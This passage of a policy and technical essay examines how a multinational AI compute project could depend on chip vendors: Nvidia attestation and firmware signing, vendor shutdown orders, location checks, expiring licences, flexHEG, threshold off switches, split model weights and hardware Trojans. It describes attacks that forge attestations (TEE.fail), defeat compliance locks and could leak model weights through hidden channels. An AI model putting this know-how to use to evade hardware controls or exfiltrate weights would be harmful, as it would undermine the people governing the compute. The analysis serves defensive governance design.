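2. At every start, the GPU measures its firmware by hashing it.
3. A verifier sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing its measurements and that number, which proves that the report isn't an old one.
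4. The verifier checks the signature and the chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for approved firmware.

Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service through which Nvidia does the last step itself, making the comparison and returning a signed token that confirms the result. The service also collects each GPU's IP address and unique identity, so Nvidia can learn which chips are in use and roughly where. This is a small example of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

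A customer can run the comparison on its own computers but still partly depends on Nvidia. Nvidia's *Integration Options* advertises local attestation as free of network dependencies after setup, but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local program still uses Nvidia's cloud services for the reference values and the revocation check. Using Intel's attestation service doesn't help much either, because it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

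### What a vendor could do under orders

All of this is ordinary security engineering, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to abuse it. The risk to a joint project is that the vendor's government might order the company to abuse it. Such orders would differ a lot in how fast they took effect and whether carrying them out required a connection to the cluster.

| Order to the vendor | When the project would feel it | Does it need a network connection? |
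|---|---|---|
| Stop answering attestation requests | At once, for work that requires a fresh check | Yes |
| Revoke certificates | At the next status check | Yes, or an updated local copy |
| Sign altered firmware | When the project installs it | No, the update can arrive on a disk |
| Withhold security patches | Over months, as attackers learn of new flaws | No |
| End repairs | Over months or years, as parts fail | No |

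The contracts already allow for the first order. NVIDIA's cloud agreement (2025) lets it suspend a customer's access when it judges this necessary to comply with the law, and in some cases notify the customer only afterwards. That agreement covers the free research version of the attestation services. A joint project would negotiate its own terms, but a contract would give little protection against a binding order from the vendor's government. In a similar case in July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, shortly after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court.

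Losing attestation wouldn't stop the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode programs can run only after attestation succeeds, but software on the customer's side enables the GPU to run them, and the owner can also turn the mode off. The loss would damage trust between the members. If one member had encrypted its model weights and set its server to release the key only to attested GPUs, its jobs would stop immediately. The others could continue without attestation, but that member would have to trust what they said the machines were running.

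Revocation works in much the same way. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a user whose GPU has a revoked certificate to stop using the GPU and get a replacement. Revocation changes nothing in the GPU, so the project could ignore this advice if it ran its own verifier. It could prepare by recording every GPU's public key on delivery and issuing its own certificates. But revocation can be targeted unusually precisely, because each GPU has its own certificate and Nvidia could revoke only those of a single cluster.

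Altered firmware is the most dangerous item on the list, because it would pass every check described so far. The chip would accept the signature, and attestation would succeed if Nvidia issued matching reference values. It is unclear whether the American government could compel a company to sign such firmware. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write and sign a weakened version of the iPhone's software so that the FBI could open a dead gunman's phone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way in and withdrew its request, and no higher court ruled on the question.

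The project's best protection is that its own staff decide when to install updates. They could test each update on a few isolated machines first, although a careful attacker would make the firmware behave normally in tests. They might also be unable to reverse an update. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use these security features and have installed version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware have no supported way to return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Blocking old versions keeps attackers from reinstalling firmware with known holes, but it makes every update riskier to install.

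Withholding patches has the clearest precedent. When the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, Google suspended business with the company, including technical support for Android. The Commerce Department then issued a temporary licence that allowed updates to existing phones, renewed it several times and let it lapse in August 2020. The American government was willing to treat a security update as an export it could permit or forbid.

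A cluster without patches becomes less secure over time. Attackers can study each patch that Nvidia gives its other customers to work out which hole it closes, and the project's machines would still have that hole. Isolating the cluster from the internet would help a good deal. The project would also go without drivers for new software. Nvidia's licence for Confidential Computing (NVIDIA, 2026) ties updates to a support contract. It also lets Nvidia terminate the agreement to comply with the law, after which the customer must stop using the software and destroy its copies. That clause has only legal force, though, and a group of governments might decide to ignore it.

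Repairs matter somewhat more than they would at the 5% failure rate assumed in the previous section. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or GPU memory. If each interruption meant replacing a GPU, the project would lose about 9% of its GPUs a year at that rate. After a year without deliveries or repairs, it would have about 36% of its growing rival's performance, compared with 40% if nothing broke.

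### The F-35 dispute

Owners of the F-35 fighter, the model for Belfield's design, have already had to think about this kind of dependence. In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* recounts that newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom then asked whether the United States could also switch off the jets it had sold to its allies.

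There is no public evidence that such a "kill switch" exists. The Belgian defence chief, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that it was possible, and the Swiss defence department ruled it out, according to OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025). *There Is No Kill Switch* reports that the American office that runs the programme also denied it. These denials come from people who bought or sold the aircraft, so they are weak evidence on their own. But RUSI, a British defence think tank, also states in *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that there is no such switch.

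RUSI finds this only partly reassuring. If the United States cut off spare parts, software updates, mission data or maintenance, an F-35 fleet would deteriorate quickly and eventually become non-viable. Mission data files help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. RUSI's *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025) quotes an analyst who says many customers depend on the United States for these files. Several allies employ their own staff to prepare them, but the laboratories are on an air force base in Florida.

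The United States can grant more independence when it wants to. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) reports that Israel is the only country allowed to operate a fully independent system for its F-35s. The United States can also withhold the jets entirely, which requires no kill switch. Turkey was a partner in the programme, made parts for the jet and had paid for its first aircraft, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system and kept the aircraft.

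Belgium decided in July 2025 to order 11 more F-35s despite this dependence. A joint cluster should cope better without updates than a fighter fleet would, because a GPU runs as fast as before on two-year-old firmware, while a jet needs new data whenever an enemy changes its radars.

### Transferring the power to approve firmware

The project could try to take over the vendor's role in approving firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI activities, suggests that if the vendor isn't trusted, it may be feasible to transfer approval to a chosen verifier by revoking the vendor's key.

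They don't work this out for a particular chip, but a chip designed for it could make the change roughly as follows. The factory burns in a fingerprint of the vendor's public key and leaves a second slot empty. At delivery, the vendor signs one last update, which writes the project's key into the empty slot and permanently disables the vendor's key by blowing a fuse. From then on, the chip runs only firmware signed by the project. The vendor has to take part, so the members need to agree on this before they buy the chips. A vendor already under orders to obstruct the project won't sign the last update.

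The members could split the new key so that any k of n members can sign firmware together and no smaller group can. With nine founders and k = 6, no supplying member could approve altered firmware or block a patch by itself, though any four members together could block a patch. Even an urgent security fix would need six governments to act. Splitting the key also protects it from theft, which can do permanent damage. In 2023 hackers published private keys that the Taiwanese computer maker MSI used to approve firmware, and MSI couldn't replace the matching public keys fused into machines it had already sold.

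Revoking the vendor's key doesn't undo what the vendor already built into the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that the boot ROM usually can't change after manufacture, so any flaw in it is permanent. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the Nvidia processor in Nintendo's Switch console that let people run any code on it, and neither company could repair the consoles already sold. A dishonest maker could also deliberately put a backdoor in the boot ROM or in the circuits beneath the firmware.

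The device keys used for attestation are a separate problem. If an untrusted maker generates a chip's private key, it can keep a copy and use it to sign false reports about which firmware the chip is running. The project could have each chip create a new key after delivery, but it would then rely on the maker's circuits to produce truly random numbers. Baker and colleagues add that firmware measures itself during secure boot, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. To rule this out, inspectors may have to take some chips apart and read the memory that holds the first stage of the firmware.

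The project would probably also lose vendor support. Nvidia might refuse to honour its warranty on chips running someone else's firmware, and the members would have to find engineers to maintain a large program written by others. They would take on that work from the first day to guard against a dispute that might never happen.

### Escrow and open designs

To maintain the firmware, the project would need its source code, the readable version that programmers work on. The usual arrangement is escrow, in which a neutral company holds the code and releases it if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends support. The contract has to provide for escrow explicitly, because Nvidia's standard licence forbids customers to reconstruct the source code.

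Escrow of the firmware code is nearly useless without control of a signing key, because the chips wouldn't run corrected firmware unless it was signed. Putting Nvidia's own key in escrow is a poor solution, because the same firmware runs on many customers' GPUs and anyone who obtained the key could attack all of them. Nvidia would be far more likely to agree to fuse a separate key into the project's chips.

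Members with access to the source code could also check the firmware that the vendor signs, even if the vendor keeps the signing key. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Each member could compile the code and compare the result with the file Nvidia signed, which would reveal any change the vendor had left out of the source code it showed them. The vendor could still hide a change in that code by making it look like an innocent mistake, and the members would also have to check the compiler.

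Some designers publish the root of trust, the part of the hardware that starts the chain of checks. In 2019, Google and several partners announced OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, and the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton began producing the first commercial version in 2025. The design distinguishes the chip's creator from its owner, who can install their own key and later transfer ownership. This is very close to what Baker and colleagues want, except that the creator still signs the first stage after the boot ROM. An OpenTitan chip could guard a server's motherboard, but it wouldn't replace the security processor inside an Nvidia GPU.

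Caliptra is a better fit for accelerators because it is a block of circuitry that designers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. Its firmware needs the vendor's signature, and the owner can require its own too. With both required, Nvidia couldn't install altered Caliptra firmware without the project's consent, but the project would still need Nvidia's signature to install a fix. Requiring both signatures seems a realistic request for a joint project, especially if it covers the rest of the GPU's firmware too.

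An open root of trust is useful only if it actually controls the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a buyer would have to confirm that it is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

### How well the protections have held up

Everything so far depends on secure boot and attestation working as advertised, but their record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite a report in which Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count doesn't show how many of these an attacker could have used in practice, and companies that search harder find more. In a low-budget attack in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. However, iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s, which suggests that sustained, well-funded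 work does improve security.

In early 2025, Google researchers showed that they could forge approval for microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, on several generations of AMD chips, because AMD had built its signature check around an example key from a public standards document. AMD was able to issue a fix, but a flaw in the hardware itself might require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per H100, so replacing 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion.

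The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, is more worrying for a joint project. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company placed a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They used its recordings to extract keys that let them forge attestations for Intel and AMD processors. They could then make an Nvidia GPU appear to be running in confidential mode when it wasn't. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on these processors, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against such devices on memory connections among the mode's goals.

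The attack requires physical access to the server, which would keep out most hackers. But the member that hosts a data centre has that access to every server in it, and the other members would most want to check that member's machines.

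## Declared locks and off switches

A declared lock restricts a chip on purpose, whereas a vendor's control over a GPU's firmware is mostly a side effect of keeping criminals out. Researchers call such locks, and related functions that only report on a chip, hardware-enabled mechanisms. These have mostly been designed to stop smuggling or to help rival states check each other's AI work. A joint project could use them in a similar way, because each member would like the machines in the other members' territory to be used according to the agreed rules.

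### Checking where a chip is

The mildest of these mechanisms only reports a chip's location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with its own private key, as in attestation, so another machine can't answer for it. The delay t then limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't send it before the question arrives, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves little, because busy networks also delay replies from chips that haven't been smuggled.

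*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the method by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). That accuracy allows only 0.8 milliseconds for the signal's round trip, so the landmark must be close and the verifier must know precisely how long the chip takes to sign. Nvidia's own version seems coarser. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, relaying a Reuters report, describes it as estimating which country a GPU is in.

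Location verification works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia now offers its own software commercially. For a joint project, location checks could confirm that half of the chips are outside the United States and that no host has moved some to a national cluster. But they would not detect a host seizing a data centre if it left the chips in place.

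### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is a real lock, since the chip slows or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permits. It could work as follows:

1. The factory stores the licensor's public key in the chip.
2. The licensor signs a permit that names one chip, has a serial number and grants a certain amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and rejects any permit it has already used.
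4. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it slows or stops until it gets a new permit.

The licence is "offline" because a permit can arrive on a disk. Counting computation means the chip doesn't have to rely on a clock that its owner might set back.

An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision normally used for training, or 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 30 days. Training usually runs at around 40% of full speed, so a permit for that many operations would last about 75 days. MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which is about 386,000 such permits. If a member's national cluster used only licensed chips and had received fewer permits than that, it couldn't have crossed the limit.

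Intel has sold server processors since 2023 with some features locked until the customer buys a licence, so the basic idea of a declared lock is commercially proven. No major designer appears to sell an AI accelerator that needs permits to keep working. A vendor could add a simple permit requirement to existing chips by firmware update, because secure boot would stop the owner from removing it. However, a flaw in the firmware could then unlock every chip at once.

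A compliance lock restricts a chip according to the work it is doing. It might block training runs above a certain size, or stop training when a model does too well on a test of dangerous abilities. Nvidia tried a crude version in February 2021, when it released the RTX 3060, a gaming GPU that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. AI training would probably be harder to recognise than mining, because training a model and running a finished one involve much of the same arithmetic.

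### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, makes the most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, which combines all of these. Each accelerator would sit with its memory in a sealed enclosure, next to a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about the work being done and, if the owners wished, enforce rules. The design would be open source so that every party could examine it, although checking that a delivered chip contains nothing extra is a separate and harder job.

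If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This precaution is sensible because a hacker could otherwise destroy the whole cluster.

The design leaves open who sets the rules. The chip's owner could set them alone, or a quorum of states could, and the chips could require several states to approve a large training run. But the guarantee processor might also block the accelerator unless it received a firmware update about every three months. That would amount to an offline licence, because whoever signs the updates could stop the cluster within about three months by not signing. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules, and a joint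 project could use such a rule to keep finished models running while its members argued about training.

They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but several problems remain unsolved and early versions may have weaker security. They also hoped that American export controls, including the AI Diffusion Rule, would create demand for the components, but the United States rescinded that rule a month after they published.

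| Mechanism | What it could enforce in a joint cluster | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nothing directly, but it can reveal that a host has moved chips | In commercial use in 2026 |
| Offline licence | The cluster stops unless the key holders renew its permits | Proven for features of ordinary processors, apparently not sold for accelerators |
| Compliance lock | Limits on the size or kind of training | Crude versions, which users have defeated |
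| flexHEG | Any rule the guarantee processor can check | A design in 2025 that still needed years of development |

### Nine founders and one off switch

Whether a lock protects the members from a supplier or the reverse depends on who holds the key. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought gives the leaders of all nine founding states off switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

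Half of the data centres would be on American soil, so American troops could cut the cable to any off switch that relied on a signal from abroad. Expiring permits would work better, because the chips stop unless a new permit arrives. The United States could still use whatever remained of the current permits, so the members would want to issue small ones.

Suppose that any one founder can stop the cluster, and that each has a 2% chance a year of misusing this power, for example to extract money from the others. The 2% is only an illustration. If the founders act independently, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is

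1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 17%

and over ten years it rises to 84%. Requiring several founders to act together reduces the risk enormously, but it also makes the switch less useful in a real emergency. Suppose the United States has seized the data centres, and each of the other eight founders has a 50% chance of daring to respond. The two risks then compare as follows.

| Founders needed to stop the cluster | Chance of misuse per year | Chance that the others stop a US takeover |
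|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 64% |
| 6 | Practically zero | 14% |

On these numbers, two or three founders look about right. Six would be a bad choice because the switch would probably fail in the case it is meant for.

The smallest percentages in the middle column are too low because they assume that allies act independently, which they don't. If there is a 1% chance each year that a quarrel leads three founders to misuse the switch together, the risk with a threshold of three is at least 1%, not 0.06%. The founders might also all hesitate for the same reason, such as fear of losing American military protection.

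A threshold also lets the majority overrule a member that is right. If two founders think a model is dangerous and the rule requires three, the cluster keeps running. One compromise is to let any single founder pause the cluster for three days, once a year, and require three founders for anything longer. If all nine founders used their pauses in the same year, the project would lose at most 27 days to them.

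Expiring permits reverse the threshold, because founders sign to keep the cluster running rather than to stop it. If m of the nine founders must sign each permit, any 10 − m of them can stop the cluster by refusing. To let three founders stop it, the project would have to require seven signatures, but then a few governments distracted by elections could shut it down by accident. If the project required six signatures because that seemed like a reasonable majority, stopping the cluster would take four founders.

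### Splitting the model weights

An off switch doesn't keep anyone from copying the models and running them elsewhere. In work published by Forethought, MacAskill therefore also suggests that the project encrypt the model weights, give each founder a part, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founders (six of nine) agree.

Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret. The project encrypts the weights with a secret number s, then picks five random numbers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>5</sub> and a large prime number p to form

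f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>x<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup> (mod p)

The first founder gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the whole curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Five values reveal nothing about s, because they fit every possible s equally well.

Requiring six of the nine founders' key shares to decrypt the stored weights fits MacAskill's voting rule, under which major decisions such as releasing the weights need the consent of six founders. The split key would also stop a founder that ignored the rule from decrypting the stored weights alone. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together have only five shares, so they would need a share from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four could block decryption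 by withholding their shares, just as they could block a major decision by withholding their consent. If the United States refused to take part, any six of the other eight founders could still decrypt the weights. Four founders could make the weights permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, unless the project kept a backup that someone else could open.

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run a model, the accelerators need the weights in usable form, and a popular model may run on thousands of them for months. Once six founders have approved loading it, a host that seizes the site has the decrypted weights inside its building. The chips then have to protect the weights, but the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access can get around today's protections. A flexHEG chip would encrypt weights before they left the device, so that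 only certain other devices could decrypt them, and would erase its keys if anyone opened it. MacAskill includes the split weights only "if technically feasible", a condition that current chips may not meet.

### What a private override does

All these rules assume that the founders hold the only keys. Suppose stopping the cluster takes three founders, but the supplying member can also stop it alone through a key that its chip company kept. If the supplier has the same 2% chance of misusing this key, the yearly risk rises from 0.06% to just over 2%. Raising the threshold to six or nine would hardly change that figure, because the supplier doesn't need anyone's agreement.

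An override that keeps the chips running is worse. The switches are meant to stop an American takeover, and American companies design most of the chips. If one of those companies can issue its own permits, or sign firmware that skips the permit check, the United States could ignore a stop supported by all eight other founders. If it could install firmware that copied the decrypted weights out of the chip, it could also take them without any shares of the split key.

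The project therefore needs to control both the keys to the lock and the keys that approve new firmware. A declared lock that only the vendor can update is probably worse for the other members than no lock, because it gives them a false sense of security and gives the vendor a ready-made way to stop the cluster.

### Nvidia's quarrel with China and Congress

Buyers also worry about undeclared locks. In July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documentation. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could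 be tracked and shut down remotely, but it published no technical evidence.

The accusation was convenient for the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and in August discouraged them from buying the H20. But American politicians had made the accusation easier to believe. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips verify their location. About a week before the summons, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring the same idea.

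Nvidia replied to both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs have none of these things and shouldn't. Its best argument is that a built-in off switch is a single point of failure, because anyone who steals or discovers the way to trigger it can disable every chip that has it. These GPUs also run in hospitals and air-traffic systems, so the damage could go well beyond AI companies.

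NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison is a good argument against letting a vendor keep control of chips it has sold, but it doesn't apply to joint owners who want a switch for their own cluster. Much of the post concerns secret controls, or ones that work without the user's consent, and a lock all the members had agreed to would be neither.

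The company's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the American government promoted in 1993. It let officials decrypt conversations using a key split between two government agencies. The chip was unpopular with the public, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could prevent the government from listening. Splitting the key did little to reassure people outside the United States, since both agencies belonged to the same government. A joint project could face the same problem if an American vendor offered to share a key with an American regulator.

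CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks are much narrower than what Nvidia describes. The owner would control the software, which couldn't slow the chip or see what it was computing. The companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The group also points out that Nvidia already collects far more revealing data from customers who use its monitoring services, and cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

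The supporters were right that the technology was ready. Four months after its blog post, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software and repeated that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. It released the software in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, the part that runs on the customer's machines is open source and can read data but not change settings. It can also send signed measurements from newer GPUs to NVIDIA's attestation service every day.

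But Nvidia was right to worry about where this would lead, because the software soon stopped being optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. At the end of the month, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify locations during inspections by BIS, the American export control agency, and that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

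Nvidia hasn't announced a penalty for companies that refuse the software, but it could punish them without a kill switch by selling its next chips to someone else. In a shortage, even software that can only read data gives a supplier some control over how customers behave.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act became milder as it moved through Congress. An early version would have required the Commerce Department to assess mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version that requires neither tracking technology nor remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

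The bill then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act was very likely to become law, but it hadn't yet.

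In June, one of the Act's sponsors offered a detailed text of it as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Regular audits at the customer's site would count, as would location checks using a landmark server or regular confirmation by a trustworthy company that it still has all the chips, so the mechanism doesn't have to be technology in the chip.

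The June text of the Act doesn't forbid kill switches, although CAIS Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, and that the section doesn't limit the department's other powers. It also orders yearly reviews of possible improvements, starting within two years, after which the department may require enhanced mechanisms in chips it allows to be exported.

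### Export controls inside a joint cluster

If the Act becomes law in roughly its June form and the founders then build MacAskill's project, the first problem is that Huizenga exempts chips in the United States from the requirements. American officials could keep a record of the location and user of every accelerator in the other members' half of the cluster, but the other members would have no equivalent record for the American half, which they have most reason to worry about.

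The department could also set different requirements for different countries and companies. It might accept yearly audits in the United Kingdom, for example, and insist on continuous location checks in South Korea. The June text favours American operators. Confirmation from a company headquartered in the United States counts as a mechanism if the company keeps continuous control of the chips, but the department must judge other companies reliable before their confirmation counts. A project could satisfy American regulators more easily by letting American companies run its data centres, but it would then depend on the United States even more.

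The Act is meant to keep chips out of "destinations of concern", which are countries under an American arms embargo and any others the department adds. No founder is likely to end up on that list. But it would be odd for the co-owners of a cluster to depend on one member's commerce secretary to keep them off it.

A joint owner could still use this technology. Location data is easy to share, because the United States loses nothing if Japan sees it too. The project could run its own landmark servers in all nine countries, apply the checks to American sites by treaty and send every founder the results. It could also adapt the open-source part of Nvidia's software. But the members would rely on Nvidia's certificates to identify the chips, unless they had recorded the chips' public keys on delivery.

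The power to stop the chips is much harder to share once one state has it. If the United States built a permit system to deny chips to China, it would hold the key, and it would have to give up that key before the lock could serve all the owners. It would have little reason to do so after spending years on the system to protect its lead. The founders should therefore agree on who will hold the keys before they buy anything. At a minimum, the treaty should commit every supplying member not to require locks in the project's chips unless the project holds the keys.

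## Hidden backdoors in chips and boards

A treaty can forbid a supplying member from putting its own locks in the project's chips, but the ban helps only against locks that someone can find. A hardware Trojan is a backdoor in a chip's circuits rather than its firmware. It has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. The chip behaves normally until the trigger fires, so it will usually pass the factory's tests.

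### Where a Trojan can enter

Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for a German federal cybersecurity agency, go through the supply chain and score each opportunity to insert a Trojan:

effort = κ / τ

impact = τ × δ

Here κ measures how much of the chip the attacker has to work out alone, from 1 for someone who can read the design code to 5 for someone who has only a finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a workplace that the chip's owner controls and 2 anywhere else. And δ is 2 if the attacker can change the design directly and 1 otherwise.

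The study assumes that the design's owner is honest. A joint project can't assume this when Nvidia or Google owns the design, so the table below scores the owner's engineers like those at the outside design firms in the study.

| Where the Trojan enters | Who could put it there | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | A firm that sells designers ready-made parts of a circuit | 0.5 | 2 |
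| The designer's own code | The designer's engineers | 0.5 | 4 |
| Design software | The software vendor | 1 to 1.5 | 4 |
| Masks (the stencils for the circuits) and fabrication | The foundry | 1.5 to 2 | 4 |
| Packaging and boards | Packaging and assembly firms | 2 | 2 |
| Distribution and shipping | Anyone who can swap the finished device | 2.5 | 2 |

The scores are crude because they multiply and divide rankings, but their order is plausible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes Matthew Hicks, who has built several hardware Trojans for research, as saying that it is a lot easier to insert one in the design than at the foundry.

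The scores don't account for how precisely an attacker can target one customer. A Trojan in Nvidia's design would go into every chip of that model, including those in American data centres, and anyone who discovered it might use it against the chips' owners. Someone who tampers with a board or a shipment can select the machines meant for the joint cluster. A state that wants to reach one customer may therefore accept the extra effort of acting late in the supply chain.

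Trojans also differ in what activates them. Some are always on, some are triggered by a condition inside the chip, such as a rare value or a certain running time, and others are triggered by a signal from outside. A supplier in a dispute can threaten to send that signal, but it has to reach the chip, which is hard if the cluster is well isolated. A Trojan with its own timer needs no connection, but nobody can cancel it once the dispute is over.

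### What each effect is worth

The most obvious use of a backdoor is to copy the model weights. A member with a copy could run the project's best model without asking the other founders, and it could steal the next model in the same way. But it would have to get the weights out of the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits at 8 bits per parameter. A hidden channel that carried a thousand bits a second would need about 250 years to leak the weights, and one that carried a million would need three months. A channel that carried a billion would need just over two hours, but anyone watching the network would probably notice it.

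A 256-bit decryption key is a much easier target, because it can leak in about a quarter of a second even at the slowest of these rates. The thief then needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which a member that hosts a data centre can get. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the American security consultancy Gladstone AI, says that some states might even be able to steal the weights themselves by recording stray signals from the machines. Others have argued that such signals carry data too slowly for this, and Harris and Harris redacted the passage that might have settled the question.

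Weakening the project's encryption seems to be the most attractive backdoor for a supplying member, because it needs no hidden channel. Chips make encryption keys from random numbers. If the supplier could predict those numbers, it could decrypt data that left the building legitimately, such as weights sent from an American site to a Japanese one. Its intelligence service would only have to record the traffic on the cable. The supplier might also be able to forge the attestation reports that the other members rely on. The machines would work normally, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

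Corrupting the results is less attractive. Developers watch the training error constantly and save copies of the model as they go, so they can rerun a suspicious stretch on other machines. They already have to look for wrong results from chips nobody has tampered with. In the 54 days of training Llama 3 that Meta reported on, six interruptions came from hardware that had miscalculated without reporting an error. A Trojan could pass for a fault of this kind, but engineers would then replace the chip.

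The gain would also be small. If a Trojan secretly wasted a tenth of the cluster's computing, and a rival's cluster was growing 2.5 times a year, the project would fall behind by

ln(1 / 0.9) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.115 years

or about six weeks. A supplier could do more harm by delaying the next delivery and blaming the shortage.

A Trojan that changed what a model learns or does would be more serious. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models and planted backdoors among the possible results of Trojans in GPUs and TPUs. In laboratory work, *FINN-Tro* (2026) lowered a neural network's accuracy on a small test board, and Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes an attack that survived the usual attempts to clean the model. It is unclear how far these results apply to a frontier cluster.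 *FINN-Tro*'s board ran circuits generated for one known network, whereas Nvidia finishes a GPU's circuits before anyone has designed most of the models the GPU will train.

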